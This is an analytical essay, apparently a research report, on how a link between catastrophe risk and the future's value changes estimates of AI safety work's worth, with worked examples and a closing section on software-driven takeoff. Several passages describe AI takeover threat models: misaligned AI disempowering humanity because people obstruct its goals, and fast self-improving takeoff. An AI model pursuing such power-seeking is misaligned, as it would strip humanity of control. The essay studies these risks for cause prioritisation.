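# Should AI safety work focus on the worlds where the long-run future matters most?

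## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety work aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm, and some of it aims to prevent catastrophes from which humanity would never recover. People who compare this work with other ways of doing good usually estimate how much a programme lowers the risk of such a catastrophe, then multiply that by their estimate of the future's average value. A programme that cuts the risk by one percentage point is therefore valued at one hundredth of the value of an average future.

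That product gives the right answer only if risk and value are unrelated, and they may well be related. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to keep very capable AI under control, how much capability computers can yield, or how well governments will cope. Any of these facts could affect both the risk of a catastrophe and the value of the future if humanity avoids one. A world, in this report, is one way these facts could turn out. A safety programme makes its difference in the saved worlds, where it prevents a catastrophe. Its value therefore depends on how good the future is in those worlds, and the average over all worlds may be a poor guide to that.

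Medicine offers a parallel. Suppose people in some country have 40 more years to live on average, and a new heart drug prevents a thousand deaths there. Multiplying these numbers gives 40,000 years of life gained. But most people who die of heart attacks are old, and if the patients the drug saves have 10 years left on average, the true gain is 10,000 years. For a motorcycle helmet that mostly saves people in their twenties, the same multiplication would underestimate the gain.

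The question matters most to longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, describes longtermism roughly as the view that improving the distant future is one of the chief moral tasks of the present. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists regard AI as this century's leading threat to that future. Doubts about the threat make causes such as poverty and global health look better by comparison. A link between the level of risk and the value of the long-run future could also change how AI safety compares with those causes, even among people who agree on how large the risk is.

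### Expected value and conditional probability

The expected value of a gamble is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. The paper then applies the same calculation to humanity's future. Suppose there is only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and that ten billion people live in each century. The expected number of future people is still 100 trillion.

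With 100 trillion lives at stake, small reductions in risk look very cheap. Greaves and colleagues take an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplied by 100 trillion lives, that reduction equals 50 million lives, at $400 each. In their AI example, if £1 billion of grants lowered the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001%, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The same sum would save roughly four lives if given to the best charities working on present-day human health.

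Both calculations multiply by the same 100 trillion. That seems fair for asteroids, because an asteroid's path has nothing to do with human politics or technology, so the worlds an impact would end are roughly typical. But an AI catastrophe would arise from within the civilisation it ended. Whatever made the AI dangerous, or left people unable to control it, might also have shaped the future people would have had without the catastrophe.

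The question calls for conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another is true. A person picked at random from the street is probably under 65, but that is much less likely if the person has just had a heart attack. Expected values can be conditional too, such as the average number of years left to heart patients rather than to people in general. The figure a safety programme needs is the expected value of the future given that a catastrophe was coming and the programme stopped it.

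### Existential catastrophe and AI takeover

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys nearly all the value the long-run future could have had, by extinction or otherwise. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. The exact definition remains unsettled. One question Greaves raises in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) is whether the defining loss should be one of expected value or of potential.

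Extinction is the clearest case but not the only one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and distinguishes all three from disasters that humanity could recover from. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example without extinction, in which a superintelligent AI disempowers humanity and creates a future worth almost nothing, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

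That example is a case of AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals at odds with human interests. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say that a takeover requires an AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The usual argument for taking the danger seriously is that people could get in the way of almost any goal they do not share, which gives a misaligned system a reason to disempower them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) stipulates an AI that is able to disempower humanity and infers that it would. The inference depends heavily on that stipulation, since a system with the same goals and less capacity might never get the chance. The size of the risk therefore depends partly on capability, which is also one of the things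 that could make the future good.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk starts from an argument for settling space quickly. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Using published estimates of how much computing power a star could supply and how much a human mind needs, he calculated that each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if computers could not run minds, and only ten billion biological humans lived around each star, the loss would exceed ten trillion potential lives a second.

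Even if delay loses that much, Bostrom concluded that a person who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anyone alive today could bring settlement forward by decades at most. A drop of one percentage point in the chance that settlement ever happens loses, in expectation, one hundredth of its total value, and he estimated that avoiding that loss would justify a delay of more than ten million years. For standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, maximising expected utility therefore simplifies to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

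He later restated the maxim as maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok ranks all OK outcomes equally, however good or poor they are. If all surviving futures were about equally good, nothing would be lost by this, and it would make no difference which worlds a safety programme saved. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a similar view, which it calls Dichotomy, that futures fall into two tight clusters, one near zero value and one very high, with little between them.

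The paper argues against three defences of Dichotomy. The first is that surviving societies all drift towards the best arrangement, but an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. The second is that value has a low ceiling that most decent futures come close to, but it is hard to believe that badness has a matching floor. The third is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it count, but rival groups could divide up space and use their shares differently, leaving total value anywhere between the extremes. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, the version of the paper posted to an online forum, objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb and so cannot be false. The objection is fair, and Bostrom himself offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, but it can still mislead in a predictable direction, and it will if the worlds that need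 saving differ from the rest.

### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell built a simple model that lets the quality of surviving futures vary. They set it out in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025); Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Value, in the model, is the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Leaving aside everything before 2100, the expected value of the future has two parts:

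(chance of surviving this century × expected value given survival) + (chance of not surviving × expected value given no survival)

If a future without survival is worth about nothing, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S, for Surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

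MacAskill and Trammell also simplify their formula by assuming that nobody today can change the chance of surviving in later centuries, and that this chance is the same whichever actions one compares. The chance then multiplies every option equally and cancels out. This assumption would fail if safety work mostly saved worlds that were likely to suffer another disaster soon afterwards.

MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near zero in value if it lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%. They use a range so that a catastrophe can still leave a little value, as a takeover by misaligned AI would on many views. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th centile of a person's probability distribution over how valuable the future could be, which means the person sees only a one in ten thousand chance of a better one.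 A takeover that fixed the future at 0.05% of the best would therefore be an existential catastrophe, while one that fixed it at 2% would count as survival with very poor flourishing.

The centile comes from one distribution covering every world, so the top of the scale is the same in every world. Suppose computers in one world can produce ten times as much value from the same hardware as computers in another. If two equally wise societies lived in these worlds, the one in the first world would score far higher. If each society's score were instead a share of the best that its own world allowed, the two would score the same, and the calculation would leave out one of the main reasons for thinking that saved worlds might be unusually good.

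For illustration, MacAskill and Trammell set S at 80% and F at 10%, which makes the expected value of the future 8% of the value of the best feasible one. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill describes survival above 80% and flourishing below 10% as close to his own views. He thinks that even a utopia in the ordinary sense, with freedom, abundance and none of today's worst flaws, might fall far short of the best possible future, so his low figure for F doesn't mean he expects misery.

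On these numbers, removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise S by 20 percentage points. Each point is worth 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future, so the total gain would be 2%. This result depends heavily on F, for which MacAskill and Trammell regard anything from 1% to 50% as reasonable. The value of one point of survival therefore varies fiftyfold across that range, which doesn't yet account for which worlds the point comes from.

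The formula S × F is sound as a description of where things stand, since F is by definition the average over the worlds that survive. The trouble begins when someone raises S and leaves F alone. Safety work adds new worlds to the surviving group, and they need not resemble the ones already in it. A formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* helps to show what happens. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without some action and P₁ the chance with it, and let K₀ and K₁ be the expected value of the future, given no catastrophe, in each case. The gain from the action is

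(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the familiar product of the change in the probability of survival and the average value of surviving futures. The second is the change in that average, multiplied by the new probability of survival. Suppose that a safety programme raises survival from 80% to 81%, and that the extra worlds are worth 2% of the best feasible future when the others average 10%. The first term is 0.1 percentage points. But the extra worlds lower the average to about 9.9%, which makes the second term about −0.08, so the total gain is only 0.02. If the extra worlds had been worth 30%, the total gain would have been 0.3. The programme can change the average without making any society better or worse, as long as the worlds it saves differ in value from the rest.

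The optimistic hypothesis is that saved worlds are better than average. One possible reason is a high algorithmic ceiling (the most capability that any algorithm could get from a given amount of computation), which makes AI more dangerous but could also make the future richer. The pessimistic hypothesis is that saved worlds are worse than average, because a civilisation that came close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways.

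MacAskill and Trammell state both and lean towards the pessimistic one, mainly because they are unsure how strongly the ceiling is tied to either risk or value. They acknowledge that this is debatable. Both could also be true, of different worlds or of the same one, in which case the answer depends on their relative size.

### What the question takes for granted

This arithmetic doesn't matter much to someone who gives the far future little weight. The first moral assumption is that what happens to people counts equally whenever it happens. Greaves and colleagues defend it with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred years. They think it is clear that one should save the two.

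The second assumption is that, other things equal, it is better for there to be more good lives. People who hold person-affecting views reject this. They care about making life go well for whoever exists, and see no loss if other people are never born. Bostrom calculated that, on such a view, if nobody alive when he wrote would live to see the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. That would be a disaster broadly comparable to world poverty or disease, and preventing it would not outweigh every other aim. If people now alive might live long enough to share in a vast future, the stakes rise again, but reaching that future quickly then matters as well as reaching it safely.

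Other critics accept that future lives count but doubt that they will be good. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long and happy future also raise the chance of a long and miserable one, since they may make the future long without making it happy. This objection is stronger for anyone who gives suffering more weight than happiness. There is also a dispute about whether the usual calculations favour survival so heavily even on friendly assumptions. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

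Greaves and colleagues reply that people with person-affecting or pessimistic views still have reason to care about advanced AI, because its values could, for a very long time, shape the lives of whoever exists. AI safety would then still matter to these people, but they would judge outcomes differently. Someone who wants there to be more happy lives would greatly value a world where technology could support vastly more of them. For someone who cares only how well lives go, the extra lives add nothing, and a badly governed world that narrowly escapes disaster is still a bad place to live.

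## How a link between risk and value changes the calculation

The future can be good on average and still be poor in the worlds that a particular programme saves. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, illustrated this with two hypotheses about human psychology. On one, violence declines until peace is lasting. On the other, some anger always remains and periodically breaks out in wars. Unlike asteroid deflection, work to prevent nuclear war mostly saves violent worlds, because that is where people tend to start such wars. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord both told Trammell they had not thought of this before.

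### The general formula

To value a programme when worlds differ, one works out its benefit in each world and adds the results, weighting each by how likely that world is:

benefit = sum over all worlds of p × d × (V − C)

Here p is the probability of the world, d is how much the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe there, V is the value of the future if that world survives, and C is the value of whatever follows a catastrophe. The risk within a world can be anything from 0 to 100%, because luck may still decide the outcome once the facts about AI and governments are settled. For now, suppose C is zero, so that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value.

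This example uses illustrative numbers for two equally likely worlds. In the high-capability world, computers can yield extremely capable AI, the risk of catastrophe is 30%, and the future is worth 10 arbitrary units if humanity survives. In the low-capability world, the risk is 5% and the future is worth 1 of the same units if humanity survives. A safety programme cuts the risk by a tenth in each world, which is 3 percentage points in the first and 0.5 in the second.

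The simple product multiplies the averages. The programme removes 1.75 percentage points of risk on average, and the average value of a surviving future is 5.5, so the estimated benefit is 0.0175 × 5.5, or about 0.096. The general formula instead adds the contributions from each world. The high-capability world contributes 0.5 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.15, and the low-capability world contributes 0.5 × 0.005 × 1 = 0.0025. The true benefit is therefore 0.1525, about 58% higher than the simple product.

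### Covariance

The gap between the two answers is a quantity that statisticians call the covariance. To calculate it, take each world and note how far the risk removed there lies above or below the average. Do the same for the value of the future, and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products across all worlds. It is positive if the programme tends to remove more risk where the future is better, and negative if it removes more where the future is worse. In general:

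benefit = (average risk removed × average value) + covariance of risk removed and value

In the example, the risk removed in the high-capability world is 1.25 percentage points above average, and the value is 4.5 above average. Multiplying 0.0125 by 4.5 gives about 0.056. In the low-capability world, both are below average by the same amounts, so the product is also about 0.056. The covariance is the average of these products, about 0.056, and adding it to 0.096 gives the true benefit.

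If either quantity is the same in every world, the covariance is zero and the simple product is exact. One reader of Trammell's essay guessed that value is nearly the same in every world, because general considerations, such as the tendency of agents to seek what makes them happier, mostly settle how good the long-run future will be. If so, nobody needs to think much about which world they are saving. But this requires those considerations to fix the value within a narrow range, and MacAskill and Trammell's range for Flourishing spans a factor of fifty. People that unsure of the average can hardly be confident that every world lies close to it.

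The same problem arises wherever people multiply uncertain estimates. Many effective altruists compare causes by multiplying scores for how big a problem is, how neglected it is and how easy it is to solve. St Jules (2020) pointed out in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* that this method underestimates a cause if the factors rise and fall together, and overestimates it if one tends to be high when another is low. One of the essay's examples is AI, whose eventual power probably affects both how much is at stake and how hard it is to make progress.

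### The simple product in published estimates

Some published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk use a single figure for the value of the future. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) calculated the cost of saving a year of life as C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost of a programme, N is the expected number of disasters in a century, L is the life-years each would destroy, and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes. For human extinction they took L to be about 10¹⁶, which is roughly a population of ten billion lasting 1.6 million years. They assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons by 1%. Using estimates of that risk from an informal survey, they calculated a cost of between 12.5 cents and $5 per life-year.

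Millett and Snyder-Beattie also warned that political instability or a war between major powers could greatly increase investment in biological weapons. A programme that removes a fixed share of the risk would therefore remove more risk in warlike worlds. But their calculation uses the same L for warlike and peaceful worlds. If a warlike world would probably have a shorter or worse future even without an attack, the true cost of a life-year is higher than their figure.

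More elaborate models can leave out the same link. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety with preparations for a collapse of the power grid and other industry. They took thousands of random samples from wide ranges for the uncertain inputs, but drew each input independently. They also expressed losses as a percentage of the long-term future, because its absolute value is hard to estimate. This works well as long as one per cent of the future is worth the same whichever cause protects it. If AI safety tends to save worlds with more valuable futures than grid preparations do, one per cent saved by AI safety is worth more, and the percentages can't be compared directly.

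The omission may not have changed the conclusion much. In Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety, the top of the range was about 600 times the bottom. A correction by a factor of 1.5, like the one in the two-world example, is small by comparison, but it is still worth making because it would shift the whole range in one direction.

Health economists face the same difficulty when they model the costs and benefits of treatments. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* notes that correlations between inputs are hard to specify and that modellers often ignore them. As a remedy, it describes estimating all the inputs together from data, which shows how they vary with each other. Researchers studying existential risk have to estimate the correlation by argument instead, because nobody has data on civilisations that developed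 advanced AI.

### The adjustment factor

The true benefit equals the simple product multiplied by an adjustment factor. This factor is the expected value of the future in saved worlds divided by its average value over all worlds.

The adjustment factor depends on the chance that a saved world is a high-capability one. The programme removes 1.75 percentage points of risk on average. The high-capability world accounts for 1.5 of those points, since it has a probability of one half and its risk falls by 3 points. So if the programme prevents a catastrophe, the probability that it did so in the high-capability world is 1.5/1.75, or 86%, compared with 50% beforehand. The expected value of the future in saved worlds is 86% of 10 plus 14% of 1, or about 8.7. Dividing this by the overall average of 5.5 gives an adjustment factor of 1.58.

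When a programme cuts risk by the same proportion everywhere, the factor depends on how much risk varies between worlds, how much value varies, and how closely the two move together:

adjustment factor = 1 + (correlation × relative spread of risk × relative spread of value)

The standard deviation of a quantity measures how far it typically lies from its average, and dividing it by that average gives the relative spread. In the example, risk has a relative spread of about 0.71 and value of about 0.82. The correlation is 1, the maximum, because the riskier world is always the more valuable one. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.58.

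A perfect correlation is a strong assumption, and MacAskill and Trammell are unsure how strong the link is. Suppose high risk goes with high value only three times in four, and low risk with low value equally often. The correlation then falls to 0.5 and the adjustment factor to 1.29. A weak link between two quantities that vary a lot can matter as much as a strong link between two that vary little. So even if capability raises both risk and value, we can't say much about the size of the factor until someone estimates how much each varies.

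### Why the factor has an upper limit

The adjustment factor cannot exceed the highest risk in any world divided by the average risk, provided that the programme cuts risk by the same proportion everywhere and no surviving future has negative value. This limit holds even if the high-capability world could be a thousand or a million times better than the low-capability one.

With proportional cuts, the factor is the average of risk times value, divided by the product of average risk and average value. Replacing every world's risk with the highest risk cannot lower the average of risk times value, which becomes the highest risk times the average value. The average value then cancels, so the factor is at most the highest risk divided by the average risk. This is a case of a more general limit that St Jules gives for products of uncertain quantities.

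If the average risk is 20%, the simple product can be too low by a factor of at most five, because no risk exceeds 100%. The average value of the future is what humanity could expect if every world survived. The simple product implies that catastrophes destroy 20% of that value, so a programme that removed all risk would restore 20%. Catastrophes can't destroy more than all of it, so the programme could restore at most five times that amount.

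In the two-world example, the adjustment factor's limit is 30% divided by 17.5%, or 1.71. If the future in the high-capability world were worth 10,000 instead of 10, the factor would rise only from 1.58 to 1.71. The programme's benefit would rise about a thousandfold, but so would the simple product, because the average value already includes the high-capability world. Someone who comes to believe that world's future is worth far more should raise their estimate of the average value. Raising the adjustment factor a thousandfold as well would count the same value twice.

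The opposite mistake is to leave the large futures out of the average. Someone who valued every surviving future at 1, as though all worlds were low-capability ones, would estimate the programme's benefit at 0.0175. The true benefit is nearly nine times that. Most of the error comes from underestimating the average, and correcting the average would remove that part without accounting for correlation.

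The limit is higher when the average risk is lower. With an average risk of 1%, the factor could in principle reach 100 if nearly all the risk and nearly all the value were concentrated in the same unlikely world. The limit therefore varies between kinds of catastrophe, and the adjustment can be larger for people who think the risk from AI is small than for people who think it is high.

No similar limit stops the factor from falling towards zero. If all the valuable worlds are perfectly safe, a programme that cuts risk proportionally saves only worthless ones, however good the future is on average. The factor is about 0.19 in a less extreme case, the example of well-run and badly-run worlds that MacAskill and Trammell use to support the pessimistic hypothesis. St Jules advises checking how large an error the correlation could cause, and ignoring the correlation if no error of that size would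 change a decision. For AI safety, this check is much more reassuring about underestimates than about overestimates.

The adjustment factor has no upper limit if values can be negative, and Trammell allowed that a future of endless violence might be worse than no future at all. Suppose the high-capability world is still worth 10 but the low-capability world is worth −9, so the average is only 0.5. The adjustment factor is then about 15, because dividing by an average so close to zero makes almost any difference look enormous. In such a case it is better to calculate the benefit directly, which comes to about 0.13, a little less than in the original example.

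### Which average to use

The average so far covers all worlds and values each by what its future would be worth if it survived. Flourishing, or F, is the average given survival, so it gives less weight to worlds that are less likely to survive. In the example, the high-capability world has a 70% chance of surviving and the low-capability world has a 95% chance, so the average is about 4.8 among surviving worlds, compared with 5.5 over all worlds.

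Saved worlds have an expected value of 8.7, which is 1.81 times this lower average of 4.8. The benefit of the programme is 0.1525 on either method, but each average needs its own multiplier. Multiplying F by 1.58 instead of 1.81 gives about 0.133, which is too low.

The limit described above does not apply to the ratio of 1.81, which can become very large when catastrophe is almost certain in the valuable world. If the risk in the high-capability world were 99%, hardly any high-capability worlds would survive, and the average value among survivors would fall to about 1.1, close to that of the low-capability world. Saved worlds would then be almost nine times as valuable as surviving ones, but the adjustment factor, which compares saved worlds with all worlds, would be only 1.74. People who expect a very rich future unless AI destroys it can therefore disagree about how far to adjust simply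 because they started from different averages.

The two-term formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* also uses the average among survivors. In the two-world example, the first term, for the higher chance of survival, is about 0.084, and the second, for the change in the average, is about 0.068. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the second term "trajectory impact", so almost half of the benefit counts as trajectory impact even though the programme only prevents catastrophes.

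Some programmes would also change the value of the worlds they save. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from terrorism this century from 1% to zero, but lowers the value of all later civilisation by 5% through its authoritarian rule. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, creating the government lowers its expected value from 99 to 95. The general formula above leaves out this loss because it assumes that the programme doesn't change V. To include the loss, we have to add the change in V multiplied by the chance that the world survives.

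### High risk and removable risk

The high-capability world in the example has three advantages as a target for safety work. Its risk is high, the programme removes a lot of that risk, and its future is very good if humanity survives. A world can easily have some of these features without the others. For example, a world might be so dangerous that no safety work has any effect, and its high risk would then add nothing to the programme's benefit. The relevant covariance is therefore between value and the risk that the programme removes.

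The table compares three programmes in the same two worlds as before. Each removes 1.75 percentage points of risk on average, so the simple product is about 0.096 for all three.

| Programme | Points removed, high-capability world | Points removed, low-capability world | True benefit | Adjustment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of the risk in each world | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1525 | 1.58 |
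| Removes equal amounts of risk | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.096 | 1 |
| Works best in the low-capability world | 0.5 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

If a programme cuts risk by the same amount in both worlds, the covariance is zero and the simple product is correct. The high-capability world is still more dangerous and still has the better future, but the programme is no more likely to save it than the other. The third programme is worth less than half the simple product. A safety technique might have this result if it worked well on modest systems and failed on very capable ones.

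The optimistic argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that safety work cuts risk by the same proportion in every world. That would be realistic if the programme stopped one catastrophe in ten wherever it occurred, but badly wrong if extreme capability made AI both more dangerous and harder to make safe.

When the cuts are not proportional, the upper limit on the adjustment factor also changes, to the most risk that the programme removes in any world divided by the average amount it removes. A programme that works in only one world in a hundred could therefore have an adjustment factor as high as 100, if that world contained nearly all the value.

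### When a catastrophe leaves some value

A programme protects the difference between V and C, and C need not be zero. An existential catastrophe leaves almost no value by definition, but the events people usually have in mind when they discuss AI risk might leave more. MacAskill and Trammell considered defining survival as continued human control but rejected the idea, partly because they don't think a future outside human control would be worth roughly nothing. They also think some people should be working to make such futures better.

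If a catastrophe leaves the same share of the value in every world, the comparison between worlds does not change. Suppose a fifth of the value remains in each world of the example. The benefit of the original programme falls by a fifth, to 0.122, and the adjustment factor is still 1.58, provided both of its averages are of the value at stake.

The result changes if highly capable AI would create something of value after taking over. Suppose a takeover in the high-capability world leaves a future worth 4, while a catastrophe in the low-capability world leaves nothing. The programme's benefit then drops from 0.1525 to 0.0925. This is slightly less than the 0.096 given by the original simple product, so the leftover value more than cancels the gain from the link between risk and value. If the takeover left a future worth 9, only one unit would be at stake in either world, so saving one would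 be worth as much as saving the other.

Other forms of life could also make up for some of what is lost if humanity goes extinct. If humans alone died out, as they might in a pandemic, MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that some other species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation. And if no intelligent life from Earth ever settled space, they think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this region instead.

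An AI takeover might be worse in this respect, because the AI could itself spread through space. If it filled the region with worthless structures, it would use up resources that aliens might have used well. C would then be negative, and more than the human future would be at stake. In the high-capability world, for example, a takeover worth −2 would raise the programme's benefit to about 0.18.

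## Why highly efficient AI could be more dangerous

The algorithmic ceiling is the most capability a computer could yield if it ran the best possible software. It is a fixed mathematical fact, but nobody knows what it is, so people planning safety work have to allow for worlds where it is low and worlds where it is high.

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell suggest that the ceiling on AI efficiency could affect both the risk of an AI takeover and the value of the future. If the ceiling is high, AI would probably reach dangerous levels faster, which makes a takeover more likely. Each unit of computation could also produce more value. Anyone who prevents a takeover has therefore probably done so in a world with a high ceiling, where the future is better than average. They still lean towards the pessimistic hypothesis, because it is unclear how strongly the ceiling is correlated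 with either risk or value.

The correlation between the ceiling and takeover risk has to be fairly strong to make much difference. Suppose high and low ceilings are equally likely, and the risk of takeover is 30% with a high ceiling and 10% with a low one. If a programme cuts risk by the same proportion in both cases, 75% of the worlds it saves have a high ceiling. With risks of 22% and 18%, the share would be 55%, and the adjustment factor could not exceed 1.1 however good the high-ceiling futures were.

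The argument is that a high ceiling on AI efficiency could allow a fast takeoff driven by software, which would leave people less time to respond and so raise the risk of takeover. Each step needs its own assumption.

### The software feedback loop

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how software alone could drive a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. AI systems would find better algorithms, become more capable by using them, and then find further improvements, all on the same hardware.

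Such a loop can easily stall. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which came out in 1959 and saved researchers trips to the library. The next photocopier's designers presumably saved some time too, but photocopiers did not improve explosively. For progress to be rapid and sustained, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance.

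In a simple model, this rate of return determines whether each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last or more. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the pace of research rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If doubling the total research done so far quadruples efficiency, the second doubling takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. If doubling the research raises efficiency by only about 40%, the second takes two years and the third takes four. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of an accelerating loop at roughly even. They cite estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling the effort generally more than doubled performance.

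In this model, the ceiling doesn't affect how fast software improves early on. With the higher returns, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in about 3.3 years, whether the ceiling allows a thousandfold improvement or a millionfold one. Under the higher ceiling, the next thousandfold improvement takes between five and six weeks. A high ceiling therefore adds to the danger only if the extra capability is dangerous, or if ideas get harder to find as software nears the ceiling, because a higher ceiling would then make progress easier from the start.

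Research can also stall long before it reaches the ceiling. In most fields the easy discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate each other's work, so a hundred times as many researchers might speed up progress only thirtyfold.

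AI researchers need computers for experiments too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If the computing power available for research stays fixed, ten times the labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also suggests that many new algorithms may emerge only at larger scales of training. Software progress might then slow whenever hardware stopped growing, even if the limit on how far software could improve were very high.

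### How high the ceiling might be

The main evidence that AI software could still become much more efficient comes from the human brain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ computer operations. In early 2025, they expected training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, to take about 10²⁹. If that model were only as capable as a person, it would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning. The comparison is loose, because language models learn much that no person knows and struggle with some things that people find easy.

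The best possible algorithms could probably do far better than the brain. A computer can apply one set of learned connections in many places at once, which biological brains cannot do. Brains also seem to get very little training for their size. If the best balance between computation and data is the same for brains as for AI models, the ideal amount of training data for a brain is roughly 10,000 times what a person encounters in a lifetime.

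The compute needed to run a mind matters as well as the compute needed to train one. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a single H100, a common AI chip, performs about ten times as many. One chip could therefore run about ten human-level minds if the software were as efficient as the brain. Guesses about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency at work such as coding and engineering range from a hundredfold to ten-millionfold. Near the top of that range, a small number of chips might be enough to run a dangerous system, and restrictions on chips would offer little protection. A high ceiling on efficiency could raise the risk in this way even if takeoff were slow.

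But brains show only that the ceiling is at least as high as they are, and that may already be high enough for a takeover. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report described in 新智元's Chinese-language article *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), argues that superintelligence could emerge even from models that never get better than a person, as long as computing power keeps growing. A thousand copies of such a model, multiplying tenfold each year, would become 100 million in five years. If large numbers can make up for limited ability, a low ceiling is less safe than one might hope, and the risk may be similar in low-ceiling and high-ceiling worlds.

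MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a way for the ceiling to affect how far a takeoff goes. Suppose a feedback loop is equally likely to run out after any number of doublings up to the ceiling. If the ceiling is a 100,000-fold improvement, or about 17 doublings, the loop would last for about eight doublings on average. A ceiling ten times higher would raise that average by between one and two doublings. On this assumption, even a very large difference in the ceiling makes a fairly modest difference to the expected length of the takeoff.

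### Recent evidence on speed

Before AI did much of the research, better algorithms were cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by about a factor of three each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse projected that over the following decade the yearly factor would average two without a software feedback loop and eight with one. Over ten years, those rates would compound to about a thousandfold and a billionfold improvement, respectively. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether such a loop has begun.

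The most detailed assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

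METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). AI was not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of signs that it soon might.

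Tadepalli disputes the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers for experiments, and METR's point about training compute does not apply to those computers. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's share falls below half. If faster research needs ever more chips, the supply of chips will limit the speed of takeoff, however high the ceiling is.

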